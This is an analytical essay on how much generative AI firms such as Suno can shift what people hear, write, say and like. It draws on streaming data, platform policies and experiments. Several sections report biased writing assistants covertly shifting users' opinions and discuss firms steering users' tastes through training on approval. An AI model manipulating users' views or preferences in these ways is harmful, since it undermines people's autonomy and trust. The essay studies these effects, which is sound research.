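This share limits how much generators can shift the mix of genres someone hears by changing their songs. Suppose AI songs make up a share s of her listening, and everything else she plays stays the same. The largest shift occurs when every AI song moves to a new genre. The old genres then lose s and the new ones gain s, so the L1 distance is at most 2s. For Deezer's listeners, that limit is between 0.003 and 0.009, even if every generator changed at once.

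The ceiling may be too low. Deezer put fraud at "up to" 85%, so the genuine share may be higher than 0.45%. If there were no fraud, it would be the full 1 to 3%, and the ceiling would be 0.02 to 0.06. Deezer also counts streams, whereas performative power averages over people. If fans of AI songs play less music than other subscribers, the average share per person is higher than the share of streams.

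Other services report a similar gap between supply and listening. GeekRadar's *Tidal will remove fully AI-generated tracks* (2026) reports that Tidal had identified about 27 million fully AI-generated tracks, or 6.3% of its catalogue. AI-generated tracks made up more than 60% of those that arrived on one day in November. In the previous three months, 96% of the 27 million had no streams.

More than a third of the music delivered to Apple Music each month is fully AI-generated, according to iMusician's *33% of Apple Music Uploads, 44% of Deezer Uploads Are AI-Generated*. It also reports that this music attracts less than 0.5% of listeners. That would be a surprisingly small share of people, since Deezer has found AI songs in the playlists of most of its new subscribers, so the figure may refer to streams.

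Of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026, nearly 57% already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists (Wendel, 2026, *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*). In a survey of streaming users in eight countries, 74% thought they had none. These were different people, but the gap suggests that many listeners have AI songs without knowing it. AI music's share of listening can still be tiny, because one AI song in a library of a thousand is enough to put someone in the 57%. People who bring their playlists to a new service may also collect more music than most.

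### What the ceiling leaves out

Deezer keeps the AI songs it detects out of its recommendations and editorial playlists, so their 1 to 3% share is what they get under a policy designed to keep it low. Deezer could probably raise that share considerably by promoting them as Spotify promotes the songs on Today's Top Hits, but that power belongs to Deezer, not the generator.

However, the policy may not be the main reason for the low share. In a Digital Music News comparison advertised beside Resnikoff's *TIDAL Fully Bans AI-Generated Music* (2026), listening to AI songs was largely similar at Deezer, Apple Music, Tencent Music and Spotify. According to The Fader (2026), Spotify says it doesn't rank a track lower for using AI. A simpler explanation is that most new songs of any kind get few listeners, and generators produce new songs in enormous numbers.

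The count also covers only songs made entirely by AI. SubmitHub, a service that musicians use to send songs to playlist editors and blogs, ran its own detector on more than a million releases from July 2026. MusicRadar's *Nearly 40% of music released last month used AI* reports that 23.2% were fully AI-generated and another 15.3% contained AI-generated audio that people had modified. A generator can also influence songs in the second group and songs that began as AI demos but contain no generated sound. Of the artists the detector had flagged during the year, 31% said they had used no AI, so the detector makes mistakes or some musicians aren't candid.

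Most generated songs never reach a streaming service. The AI Musicpreneur, a website about AI music, put Suno's output at about 7 million tracks a day in February 2026. Deezer receives 90,000 a day from all generators together, or about one for every 80 that Suno makes. So the usual audience for a Suno song is probably the person who asked for it, and perhaps a few friends. Deezer's data don't include that listening. For a heavy user of Suno, generated songs might be a third of everything she plays, and the ceiling on the direct shift in her listening would be 0.67 instead of 0.009.

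Finally, the ceiling leaves out taste shifts and changes in what human musicians record, either of which could affect the other 99% of listening.

### How much of the market does Suno have?

The best-known figure comes from the Sonic Intelligence Academy (SIQA), which runs a weekly chart of AI music. Wieduwilt reports that 90.4% of the artists who submitted songs to the chart in the first quarter of 2026 had used Suno. BandLab came second with 3.6%, and Udio and ElevenLabs were each below 1%.

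Suno's 90.4% share was measured among 828 artists who had chosen to enter an AI music chart. The sample leaves out people who make songs for fun and never release them, and people who release AI songs but would rather not mention it. It also leaves out most Udio users, who can't download their songs, so Udio's share of the chart would be tiny however popular it was. Suno may well be the largest song generator, but this figure is its share of a small and unusual group.

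If those shares held for everyone who releases AI music, the HHI of that market would be about 8,200, close to a monopoly. But if the market is all the music people stream on Deezer, Suno's share is at most about 0.4% after excluding the 85% of AI streams that are fraudulent, and it would add less than one point to that market's HHI. Whether Suno looks dominant or negligible therefore depends on how the economist defines the market.

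A new Suno model could have a large effect on the people who make songs with it, but its direct effect on Deezer's subscribers would have to be small. Even Suno's power over its own users depends on what they would do if they disliked a change, such as the move to v6. SIQA's latest report covers submissions from April to 20 August, before v6 came out, so its next one could show whether artists left. If few did, that might be because they liked v6, hardly noticed the difference, or had nowhere else to go. These explanations have very different implications for Suno's power, and its market share wouldn't show which one is right.

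### Services and distributors as gatekeepers

A song made with Suno reaches strangers only if other companies agree to carry it. A musician usually sends it to a distributor, which delivers it to the streaming services. Wieduwilt reports that 75.8% of the artists in SIQA's sample used one distributor, DistroKid. DistroKid could cut most of these artists off from listeners, at least until they signed up with another distributor.

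Streaming services now differ widely in how they treat fully AI-generated songs. GeekRadar's *YouTube is cutting fully AI-generated music out of subscription payouts* (2026) reports that YouTube joined the stricter services on 4 December 2026.

| Service | What it does with songs made entirely by AI |
|---|---|
| Tidal | Removes them from 9 December 2026 and rejects new ones |
| Deezer | Labels them, keeps them out of recommendations, and will let users hide them from search |
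| YouTube | Gives them no share of subscription revenue |
| Apple Music | Asks suppliers to label them and runs its own detector |
| Spotify | Doesn't rank them lower, but filters spam and requires consent for imitations of a singer's voice |

These policies affect Suno's performative power because, by definition, that power depends on how other firms behave. Once Tidal removes the songs, Suno's power over Tidal's subscribers falls even if Suno changes nothing, because a new Suno model can then hardly affect what they hear, except through songs made only partly with AI.

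The theory of strategic classification also applies to these policies, this time with the streaming service as the firm and the musician as the person who adapts. Tidal still accepts songs made with some help from AI, so a musician can keep her place in the catalogue by recording her own vocals. GeekRadar notes that Tidal will reject tracks whose metadata identifies them as fully generated. For some people, the easiest response will be to change the metadata rather than the song.

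In SIQA's first quarter, 19% of submitters called their tracks fully AI-generated. SIQA (2026) reports that 86% of submissions in the following months involved "meaningful human creative contribution". Both figures rely on artists' own descriptions, and artists have had a growing reason to report human involvement.

Distributors may influence the generators themselves. The AI Musicpreneur reports that Believe, a large distributor, blocked songs made with Suno because Suno's models lacked licences, while it signed licensing deals with ElevenLabs and Udio. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno v6 AI music models launch in partnership with Warner Music* (2026) reports that by September 2026 Believe was a partner in the launch of Suno's v6. The block may have pushed Suno to replace its models, but Suno's settlement of a lawsuit with Warner could alone explain the change.

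Playlist editors and other human curators also approve AI songs less often. SubmitHub found that they approved 16% of the songs that were probably AI-generated, compared with 31% of the rest. The AI songs may have been worse, so the gap doesn't measure prejudice against AI. SubmitHub has since stopped accepting fully generated songs.

### Fiction and pictures

No figures comparable to Deezer's seem to exist for fiction or pictures. A streaming service receives the songs, scans them and logs every play, so one company can work out both shares. An online bookshop can count sales of a novel but can't see which paragraphs came from Sudowrite. A picture made with Midjourney might appear on a book cover, in an advertisement or in a message to a friend, and no company records everyone who looks at it.

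Even with such figures, the ceiling of 2s would need to be applied more carefully to fiction. Suppose generated passages make up a fifth of the words in some serials, and those serials are 5% of what people read. Generated words are then 1% of all reading, which suggests a ceiling of 0.02. But a single generated passage can determine whether the heroine survives, and so change the ending of the whole serial. If the outcome is the share of reading that goes to stories with happy endings, s should therefore be the serials' full 5% share, which gives a ceiling of 0.10.

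An image model's market share can differ from its developer's, because anyone can download some models, such as Stable Diffusion, and run them on a home computer. The developer can release a new version but can't replace the copies people already have. Suno, by contrast, runs its models on its own servers and could move all its users to v6. If two image models each produced a third of the world's generated pictures, but only one ran on its developer's servers, that developer would have far more power over existing users than the other developer would.

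### Do rivals help if they make similar work?

How well leaving protects a user depends on what the other generators make. Suppose Suno replaced its warm acoustic sound with a polished dance sound, and a user preferred the old one. If a rival's songs resembled Suno's old ones, she could switch to the rival, so Suno would have little power over her. Similarity between rival models therefore limits any one firm's power to change what its users get today.

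Being able to switch to a rival doesn't protect a listener from effects that all the models share. If every rival's songs had the same strong beat as Suno's, for instance, she would hear it whichever model she used.

Language models do seem to have a lot in common. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Nearly all the answers fell into two groups, a larger one that described time as a river and a smaller one that described it as a weaver. A writer who switched from one of these models to another to avoid the river metaphor would probably have got it again.

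A one-line metaphor is a severe test because it leaves little room to be original. Newer models have also replaced the ones that Jiang and colleagues studied, and their result may not hold for music or pictures, where the models and training data are different. The result still shows that counting rivals can exaggerate how much choice people have. A market of 25 equal firms has an HHI of only 400, even if all their models write similar metaphors about rivers.

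A shared licensor could cause several song generators to change in the same way. The AI Musicpreneur lists Warner, Universal, Merlin and Kobalt among Udio's licensors, and Merlin and Kobalt among those of ElevenLabs. Warner also licenses music to Suno. If Warner insisted that no generator imitate a certain style, both Suno and Udio might have to comply, and users who switched between them would find the style missing from both. This would have the same effect as the collusion that Hardt and colleagues describe, without any agreement between the generators. There is no sign that a licensor has made such a demand.

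Competition might also make work more varied. In *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* (2024), Manish Raghavan models people who use AI to produce work and compete for the same audience. Their work is less varied than would be best for everyone, but it becomes more varied as competition gets stronger, because people who make the same thing have to share the reward. He tested the idea by having language models play Scattergories, a word game that rewards answers nobody else has given. A model that does best alone may not do best against others, so stronger competition could also favour generators that are less alike.

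The competitors Raghavan studies are the users of the models rather than the firms that run them, and his result depends on those users being rewarded for being different. Songwriters looking for listeners have this incentive, since people who already have a hundred similar ballads don't need another. It disappears when someone uploads songs and has bots play them, because bots will play the same song repeatedly.

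## What have experiments found about generators changing what people make, say and like?

Experiments have shown that text generators can change the opinions people report, the stories they write and the words they choose when they speak. Most took place in a single online session, so they show effects within minutes rather than months. None of the researchers set out to measure performative power, but many did what its definition calls for by randomly assigning people to different versions of a generator, or to either a generator or none, and recording what each person did.

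### Writing assistants with an opinion

Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested whether biased autocomplete, which suggests the next few words as somebody types, would change what the writer thinks. They ran two online experiments with 2,582 participants in all (Dolan 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*).

In one experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised tests in education. Some wrote alone. Others used an editor in which GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, kept suggesting phrases of about 24 words in favour of the tests. They could insert a suggestion by pressing tab. The rest read a list of the model's arguments and then wrote alone.

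In a survey afterwards, people who had seen the suggestions were nearly half a point closer to the model's side, on a five-point scale, than people who had written alone. The list of arguments had a weaker effect, so the suggestions did more than pass on information. Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggested text. Those people selected themselves, but that probably made the shift look smaller, since people who disagree with an assistant tend to accept less of its text.

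In the other experiment, the researchers asked 1,097 people for their opinions weeks in advance. Each person then wrote about one of four topics, such as fracking or the death penalty, either alone or with suggestions from GPT-4. The opinions of people who got suggestions again moved toward the model's side, while those of people who wrote alone did not change. Warning people about the bias made no difference, whether the warning came before or after they wrote. If that holds more widely, telling users that a generator is biased would do little to reduce its maker's performative power.

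Both experiments compared an assistant with no assistant. A firm with millions of users is more likely to be choosing between two versions of its assistant, and an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers allows that comparison. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone, a third had an assistant that supplied arguments for social media, and a third had one that supplied arguments against it.

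People with an assistant were about twice as likely to argue its side as people without one. In a survey after the task, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. On average, the favourable assistant moved opinion by 0.22 standard deviations, and the critical one by 0.19 in the other direction. A firm that switched people from the critical assistant to the favourable one would therefore move opinion by about 0.4 standard deviations, nearly twice as much as if it gave the favourable assistant to people who had none.

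People took the survey without the assistant, but only minutes after writing, so they may have been repeating what they had just typed. I suspect this because Jakesch and colleagues also asked people what they had thought before the task. Random assignment should have made the groups' earlier opinions nearly equal, but the answers differed in the direction of the assistants by 14% of a standard deviation. Either people had forgotten what they used to think, or the essay was influencing whatever they said about social media. Dolan reports that nobody knows whether the shift in the 2026 experiments lasted for weeks either.

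Haste explains only part of the assistants' effect on what people wrote. On a scale from −1 (every sentence against social media) to 1 (every sentence in favour), each assistant moved the posts of people who finished in under 160 seconds by an average of 0.38. Among people who took four to six minutes, the shift was still 0.20. Even when the assistant contradicted their own views, only 30% of people said that its suggestions were unbalanced.

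*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests how a writer can lose control of an essay as a whole while still controlling each sentence. Participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but they could judge only the ideas the assistant presented. A writer with ten opinions about social media, six of them critical, could agree with every idea she accepts from an assistant that favours social media and still publish an essay that leaves out most of what she thinks. The study was observational and not designed to establish cause and effect.

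Jakesch and colleagues made their assistants as one-sided as they could, and independent judges agreed that 86% of the complete sentences the assistants suggested supported the intended view. Ordinary assistants are presumably less one-sided, so this design suits a study of what firms could do better than a study of what they are doing now.

A firm may also be able to change what people publish without changing anyone's mind. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,501 British adults gave their views on political questions and an AI model wrote a paragraph for them. The researchers asked them to edit the paragraph until it reflected their opinion. Participants edited only 23% of the paragraphs, and half of those edits left at least about 96% of the text unchanged. Most of the differences between the model's paragraphs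 and what people would have written themselves therefore remained in the final text.

### Stories written with AI help

People who write stories seem to edit much more. Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, asked 200 people to write a story of 250 to 350 words and 400 others to write a short sales pitch for a camera. Half of each group wrote alone, while the other half could chat with GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI model, and had to do so at least once.

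Jo and Raghavan tested whether the model made people's texts more alike by using seven embedding models to measure how similar each text was to the others in its group. They did this for both tasks and for two ways of rewarding the writers, which makes 28 comparisons. Texts written with AI were significantly more similar in 19 of them. Stories written with AI overlapped no more in their exact wording than stories written alone, so the similarity was probably in the plots and the style.

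The model's first drafts were 43% more alike than the texts people submitted, on average across the embedding measures. Many of the drafts began with "I woke up in". Of the people writing stories with AI, 91% asked for at least one complete draft, but they usually revised it or asked for something different. Studies of raw output, such as the one in which 25 models kept comparing time to a river, can therefore overstate how much a generator narrows what its users publish.

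*What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing* (2026) compares stories that only AI wrote and revised with stories that only people wrote and revised. The AI stories received higher creativity ratings (5.10 against 4.35) but scored lower on a measure of diversity (0.19 against 0.53). The same caution applies here, because these figures compare two sources of stories and don't measure the effect of one on the other.

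Raghavan's earlier theory predicted that AI-assisted work becomes more varied when people compete, and the new experiment tested something close to this. Half the writers could earn a bonus for originality and half for technical quality. When writers used AI, the originality group's pitches were more varied than the other group's on six of the seven embedding measures. The stories mostly differed in the same direction, but not by enough to rule out chance. The two groups also read different instructions (one imagined a contest with thousands of entries, the other a school assignment), so the bonuses may not have caused the difference. Either way, the same generator affected people differently depending on what they were trying to do. A novelist competing for readers may well resist a generator's influence more than a study participant paid a flat fee does.

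Stories were more alike when writers kept a lot of the model's text. When writers kept little of it, their stories were about as varied as those of people who wrote alone. Copying may not have caused the similarity, because the writers chose how much to keep. People with more experience of AI tended to keep more, so these effects might not shrink as users become familiar with the tools.

*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) popularized the finding that AI help makes stories more alike. Doshi and Hauser asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story. Some wrote alone, some could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence idea, and some could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers had been offered ideas.

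When writers were offered one idea, readers rated their stories 5.4% higher for novelty and 3.7% higher for usefulness (roughly, how publishable a story was) than stories by people who wrote alone. With up to five ideas, the gains were 8.1% and 9.0%. Nearly all of the benefit went to writers who had scored low on a creativity test, and the ideas made little difference to the ratings of the highest scorers' stories.

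The stories also became more similar. Doshi and Hauser scored each story's similarity to the average of the others in its group on a scale from 0 to 100. Stories by people who wrote alone averaged about 90.0, and the offer of one idea added 0.87 points, or about 1%. People often misquote the size of this effect. The 10.7% figure in later work is 0.87 as a share of the 8.1-point range between the least and most typical human stories. Judging by the reported standard errors, the effect is about half a standard deviation, which is noticeable but leaves the stories far from identical.

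Greater similarity among stories doesn't itself measure performative power, since a generator could change every story completely and leave the group as varied as before. Doshi and Hauser also measured something closer to the definition, which is how similar each writer's story was to an AI idea. They used the AI idea the writer had requested, or a random one on the same topic if she hadn't requested any. Offering writers one idea raised this similarity by 4.3 points, from 82.9.

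### Does the effect depend on the ideas?

In *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*, Wan and Kalman (2025) suspected that the stories had converged because GPT-4 was given the same prompt every time. When they ran that prompt 30 times, the ideas had an average similarity of 91.0. They then had a model invent ten fictional authors, such as a comedy-loving technophile from the Caribbean, and asked for 30 plots in the style of each. Plots from different fictional authors had an average similarity of 82.9.

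Wan and Kalman gave these more varied plots to a new set of writers and found no increase in similarity. On Doshi and Hauser's similarity measure, stories averaged 90.6 when people wrote alone, 90.1 when they could request one plot and 90.2 when they could request up to five. Another of Wan and Kalman's analyses found that stories in the one-plot group were significantly more varied than those people wrote alone, but a more conservative test of the same data did not.

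With only 97 stories, the new experiment could have missed a real effect, but a 95% interval calculated from its regression for one plot runs from about −1.4 to 0.4 points, which excludes the 0.87 that Doshi and Hauser found. The larger weakness is that nobody in the new experiment received ideas from the original prompt. The comparison is therefore between two experiments with different writers and topics, which might explain the different results.

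If Wan and Kalman are right, a firm could reduce or remove the effect on variety by adding a different hidden instruction to each user's request, without retraining its model. An experiment that compared writers with AI to writers without it would then measure the effect of only one setting of the product. To find out how much power the hidden instruction gives the firm, researchers would have to randomly assign writers to one hidden instruction or another.

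### A month without ChatGPT

*When ChatGPT is gone* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) has the longest follow-up among the writing experiments. For a week, 61 students did two creative tasks a day, such as listing unusual uses for a brick or inventing features for a product. On days two to six, 31 of them used ChatGPT and the other 30 worked alone. Everyone worked alone on days one and seven, and again in a follow-up on day 30.

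While the students had ChatGPT, raters scored their work higher than the control group's, and their ideas were more alike. Most of the advantage disappeared on day seven, when they had to work without ChatGPT. (One table shows them still slightly ahead in novelty on day 30, although according to the text there was no difference.) But their ideas remained more alike. On day 30 their average similarity was 0.39, against 0.33 for the control group, though the two groups had been nearly equal before the experiment.

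Testing for lasting effects requires taking the generator away and waiting, as the researchers did here. I wouldn't put much weight on the day-30 result, though, because it comes from one task, listing uses for a sponge. In a group of 31 people, a few who happen to think alike can noticeably raise the average similarity, since each person's ideas are compared with everyone else's. The study also measured which ideas the students came up with, not which ones they liked. Someone might remember a kind of answer that ChatGPT used to give and reuse it without finding it any better than the alternatives.

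### "Delve" in podcasts

Writers may paste in words they would never say, so speech is better evidence than writing that a generator has changed people's own habits. *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that words typical of language models, such as "significant", became more common across about a thousand conference talks. But conference speakers often read from notes, which a chatbot may have helped to write.

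In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) looked for the same change in podcasts. They have since extended their data to April 2026. They used software to keep only episodes with a real exchange between speakers, then removed those that sounded scripted with a classifier trained on human judgements, which left 824,634 episodes.

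To find out which words ChatGPT favours, the researchers had several of its models polish human-written scientific abstracts and compared the words before and after. The models favoured "delve" most. It was difficult to estimate how often podcasters would have said "delve" if ChatGPT had never existed, because all English speakers live in a world with ChatGPT, so there is no control group.

They built a comparison, called a synthetic control, out of other words. They started with words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids, and removed the 20 closest in meaning to "delve", because a person who starts saying "delve" may stop saying "explore". From the rest, they picked the 100 words whose monthly use had been closest to that of "delve" in the six years before ChatGPT's release, and weighted them so that their average followed "delve" as closely as possible over that period. If the weighted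 average was 1.00% of episodes a year after the release and "delve" appeared in 1.44%, the estimated effect of ChatGPT would be a 44% increase.

The real estimate for science and technology podcasts was also 44%, averaged over the 13th to 18th months after the release, with a 95% interval from 22% to 63%. As a check, the researchers repeated the procedure for each of the 100 comparison words as if it were the one ChatGPT favoured. None departed from its synthetic control as much as "delve" did.

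The effect was weaker elsewhere. Use of "delve" was about 30% above the estimate in education and business podcasts, 9% above it in a sample of all categories and 7% below it in sports. Of the 36 words ChatGPT favours most, 28 became more common after the release, but the increase was clear for only 13. Words that ChatGPT avoids didn't become rarer.

The comparison assumes that ChatGPT didn't change how often people say the 100 comparison words, which is a version of the no-interference assumption applied to words. Yakura and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee this. The classifier was also only about 90% accurate, so it may have missed some scripts written with ChatGPT. Still, when the team tested 28 earlier dates as if ChatGPT had appeared then, the words ChatGPT uses unusually often showed no such acceleration.

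Use of "delve" peaked around the middle of 2024 and then fell. In the last six months of the data, it was 15% below its synthetic control in science and technology podcasts and 35% below in the sample of all categories. Other favourites, such as "boast" and "meticulous", stayed more common.

Of the two explanations that Yakura and colleagues offer for the fall, the idea that people began to avoid "delve" once it became known as a sign of AI fits the timing better than the idea that OpenAI's models came to use it less. The models did come to use it less. When GPT-3.5 edited scientific abstracts, the odds that "delve" appeared were about 380 times those in the originals, and the ratio was 40 for GPT-4o and below 1 for GPT-5. But GPT-4o was the model that most people got in mid-2024, and it still used the word far more than people did, so it is very unlikely to have led speakers to use "delve"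 less than they had before.

The choice of time window matters when measuring a generator's power. Measurements of the same generator and the same word, "delve", found an increase of 44% at first and a decrease of 15% later. Performative power counts both as changes, though only the first would have suited a firm that hoped to make "delve" popular.

### Cup or mug?

Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment comparing two versions of a chatbot based on GPT-4o. In a game played by 496 people, the chatbot described one of six pictures and the player had to find it. One version always said "cup", for example, while the other always said "mug". After each round, the player described the picture aloud. After the game, the players spent three minutes on arithmetic and puzzles, then described new pictures without the chatbot.

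In those last descriptions, people used a given word 58% of the time if the chatbot had used it and 23% of the time if the chatbot had used the alternative. The researchers estimate the difference at 36 percentage points. Only 15 people noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

The players had to describe the new pictures for a future player of the same game, so they may have kept using the chatbot's words because those words had worked. A final task reduces this worry a little. When people were asked which of two words they would prefer for an object, action or quality in a picture, they chose the chatbot's word 63% of the time. They would presumably have chosen the same word only 37% of the time with the other version of the chatbot, so switching versions changes the preference by about 26 points.

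This result is about as close as these experiments get to a change in what people like, measured with the generator absent. But the measurement came minutes after the game, and few people care whether they say "cup" or "mug", so a generator should have unusual power over that choice.

The table restates five of these results using the definition of performative power, measuring distance as the absolute difference between averages. Apart from sampling error, each result is a lower bound on the power of whoever could make the switch.

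| | Population | Switch | Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased autocomplete | People writing about standardised tests | From no assistant to one that favours the tests | Opinion just after writing | Nearly 0.5 on a five-point scale |
| Opinionated assistants | Americans writing about social media | From an assistant against social media to one in favour | Opinion just after writing | About 0.4 standard deviations |
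| Story ideas | People writing very short stories | From no AI to the offer of one idea | Similarity of the story to an AI idea | 4.3 points out of 100 |
| Podcasts | Speakers on science and technology podcasts | From a world without ChatGPT to one with it | Share of episodes with "delve", 13 to 18 months later | 44% of the expected share |
| Picture game | Players recruited online | From a chatbot that says "mug" to one that says "cup" | Chance of saying "cup", minutes later | 36 percentage points |

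Only the studies of opinionated assistants and the picture game compare two versions of a generator. The podcast result is the only one from outside a paid task. It includes any spread of words from person to person, since a podcaster who has never used ChatGPT can pick up "delve" from a guest. It is also the least useful for measuring the effect of any single decision by OpenAI, because it compares the world with ChatGPT to a world without it.

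### Songs and pictures

A brief search found no experiment in which people heard AI-made music or saw AI-made pictures for a while and later chose among works without the generator. It also found none on how such exposure changes the later work of human artists. The search was too short to rule out that such experiments exist. But the experiments above tested opinions, stories and words, so they aren't evidence that song or image generators shift taste.

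Research on how people respond to AI art often tests whether they like a work less when they think a machine made it. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) describes several such experiments. In one, Grassini and Koivisto had 201 people rate 40 images, and people liked an image less if they believed that AI had made it. In another, listeners heard only music by human composers and were more likely to credit a human with the excerpts they liked. Liking a work may therefore affect people's guesses about who made it, as well as being affected by them. These experiments don't show a shift in taste, because they record reactions to the works presented and don't check what people choose later. They do show why such a shift would be hard to measure. If listeners guess which test songs came from a generator, their choices will reflect their opinion of AI as well as their opinion of the sound.

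An experiment with pictures of faces comes somewhat closer to measuring a change in perception. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports that people judged whether sets of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, saw a biased AI system's answer and could then change their own. They changed their answer in about 33% of the trials in which the system disagreed with them, and in 0.3% of those in which it agreed. Working with the biased system also made their judgements more biased. However, it was reasonable for them to defer to the system, because the question had a correct answer and the researchers had told them that the system had been trained for the task. People don't have the same reason to defer to Midjourney about whether a picture is beautiful.

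Wei and colleagues cite the experiments on biased writing assistants, among others, to support their model's assumption that users' tastes drift toward a generator's output. Going from opinions to tastes is a big leap, because a good argument can change someone's mind about standardised tests, but there are no comparable arguments for preferring dance music to acoustic. However, people often come to like songs just by hearing them repeatedly, so taste in music could be easier to change than opinion.

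The podcasts may be the best guide so far to how generators affect human artists, because they show people picking up a generator's patterns in work they do without it. A songwriter who makes her demos with Suno might similarly start using the chord changes Suno uses most when she plays the piano. She might also drop them as soon as listeners begin to recognise them as the sound of AI, as seems to have happened with "delve".

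## What could a generator gain by steering if it is trained on audience response?

A firm that trains a generator on audience approval can raise its score by making songs people already like or by shifting their tastes toward the songs it makes. Hardt and colleagues draw a similar distinction between learning and steering, and they prove that a firm with little performative power has little to gain from steering. Their proof covers only a single change of model, and a firm that keeps retraining on its audience's response could, in theory, move tastes a long way without trying to.

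### How audience response gets into training

According to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno launches v6 AI music models* (2026), Suno learns what people are likely to enjoy from "signals" about which of a song's two versions a user preferred. The user data behind v6 consists of these preferences rather than the audio that users upload. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Suno's Mikey Shulman*, Suno's chief executive says that the company feeds these preferences back into its models through reinforcement learning, which trains a model to make more of the outputs that score well. He also agrees with his interviewer that a music company can rely on such data more than the makers of text models, who have to worry about flattering their users.

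Midjourney asks users for ratings directly. Its February 2026 announcement, *V8 Rating Party!*, asked them to pick the more beautiful picture from each pair. The company had made the pictures plain, and some of them bad, to find out what new things people wanted. Such ratings can affect people who never rate anything. The Decoder's *Midjourney's new personalized image feature lets you generate images* explains that Midjourney used its community's combined preferences to fill in whatever a prompt left open. When the company introduced personalisation, users had to rate or like at least 200 pictures before their own preferences could replace the community's.

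*MusicRL* (2024) describes training MusicLM, an earlier music generator from Google, on users' preferences. The researchers used people's choices between pairs of outputs to train a reward model, a second model that estimates how much people will like a piece of music. They then trained the generator to raise the reward model's score. Excluding ties, listeners preferred the new version to the original 74% of the time.

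A firm could also train on plays. Suno logs playback and "likes", according to its *Privacy Notice*, but that doesn't mean it trains on this data.

### Learning and steering

Suppose a firm has data from an old model, θ_old, and is considering a new one, θ. Let R(θ_old, θ) be the new model's average loss on the old data. Hardt and colleagues split the new model's performative risk like this:

PR(θ) = R(θ_old, θ) + [R(θ, θ) − R(θ_old, θ)]

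The term before the brackets is the loss the new model would have if people went on behaving as they did under the old one. The term in brackets is the change in that loss caused by people responding to the new model. A firm that learns minimises only the first term, which gives the model θ_SL (for supervised learning), while a firm that steers minimises the whole sum, which gives the performatively optimal model, θ_PO.

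In the earlier example of a service with two default styles, learning keeps the acoustic default because acoustic does better than dance on the requests users make while acoustic is the default. A firm that took into account how users would respond to a switch would choose dance, because many of them would accept the new default.

A firm doesn't need a theory of its users to steer them. In A/B testing, a firm gives different versions to random groups and keeps the one that does best, which Hardt and colleagues count as a way of optimising over people's responses. If the dance default wins the test because it changed what users ask for, the firm has steered them, perhaps without noticing. If the test lasts a week, the firm selects only for changes that appear within that week.

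### How much could steering add?

Hardt and colleagues limit the gain with an inequality:

PR(θ_SL) ≤ PR(θ_PO) + 4·L_z·P

P is the firm's performative power, and L_z is the most a model's loss can change per unit of change in a person's data. If L_z is 1 and P is 0.01, a firm that only learns has a loss at most 0.04 higher than that of a firm that steers perfectly.

The proof uses the earlier result that any two models in the action set lead to data at most 2P apart. With these numbers, a model's average loss can differ by at most 0.02 between the old data and the data that results from deploying it. The firm chose the learned model because it had the lowest loss on the old data, so the steering model can't do better there. After deployment, the learned model's loss may rise by up to 0.02 and the steering model's may fall by up to 0.02, so the steering model's loss can be at most 0.04 lower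 than the learned model's.

The factor of 4 is often larger than necessary. If the old data come from the model in use today, from which P is also measured, each of the two changes is at most 0.01 and the ceiling falls to 0.02. If today's model is also performatively stable, learning does not change it, so people have nothing new to respond to. Only the steering model's loss can then change, and the ceiling falls to 0.01.

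A large P makes the inequality much less useful. In the example with two default styles, switching to dance changes half of all requests, so P is 0.5 if each changed request counts as 1 and nobody changes in the other direction. The general ceiling on the gain is then 2, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1. Since the acoustic default is stable, the tightest version applies and gives a ceiling of 0.5. The true gain is 0.3, as the error falls from 40% to 10%.

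A firm with little influence may gain far less from steering than the ceiling allows. In the earlier coin example, steering lowers the loss by about 0.004. If the forecast had half as much influence on the coin, the ceiling for any fixed set of forecasts would halve, but the formulas in *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* imply that the gain would fall by 85%, to about 0.0006.

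Competition also reduces the gain. Hardt and colleagues show that when each user picks a firm at random, the model that all the firms share at equilibrium approaches a stable one as the number of firms grows. If the firms colluded, they would all choose the optimal model instead.

### From prediction errors to approval

Hardt and colleagues prove their inequality for prediction errors. They remark that the distinction between learning and steering applies to any objective, but they don't extend the inequality itself. Extending it to approval takes one step. Let a(z; θ) be the share of model θ's songs that a person with tastes and requests z would like, and let the loss be −a. The proof never uses the fact that the loss is an error. It needs only that the firm picks the model with the lowest loss on the old data, and that a small change in z can't change the loss by much. So

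approval under steering − approval under learning ≤ 4·L_z·P

If L_z is 1, P is 0.01, and people like 70% of the learned model's songs, steering could raise that to at most 74%.

However, the firm has to know more than it would for prediction. It can test a new prediction model on an old case by comparing the new prediction with what happened. But a record that Ana liked one of the old model's songs doesn't show whether she would like a song from the new model. The firm has to estimate that with a reward model, and the inequality doesn't account for any mistakes the reward model makes.

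P must also measure changes in people's tastes and requests, because z now describes those. So in the earlier example with three scores, the 0.02 for later choices made without the generator is closer to the P in the inequality than the 0.20 for songs kept, unless the new default also changed what users asked for.

Even then, the inequality would be hard to apply, because an upper bound on the gain requires an upper bound on P, and 0.02 is only a lower bound.

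### Retraining again and again

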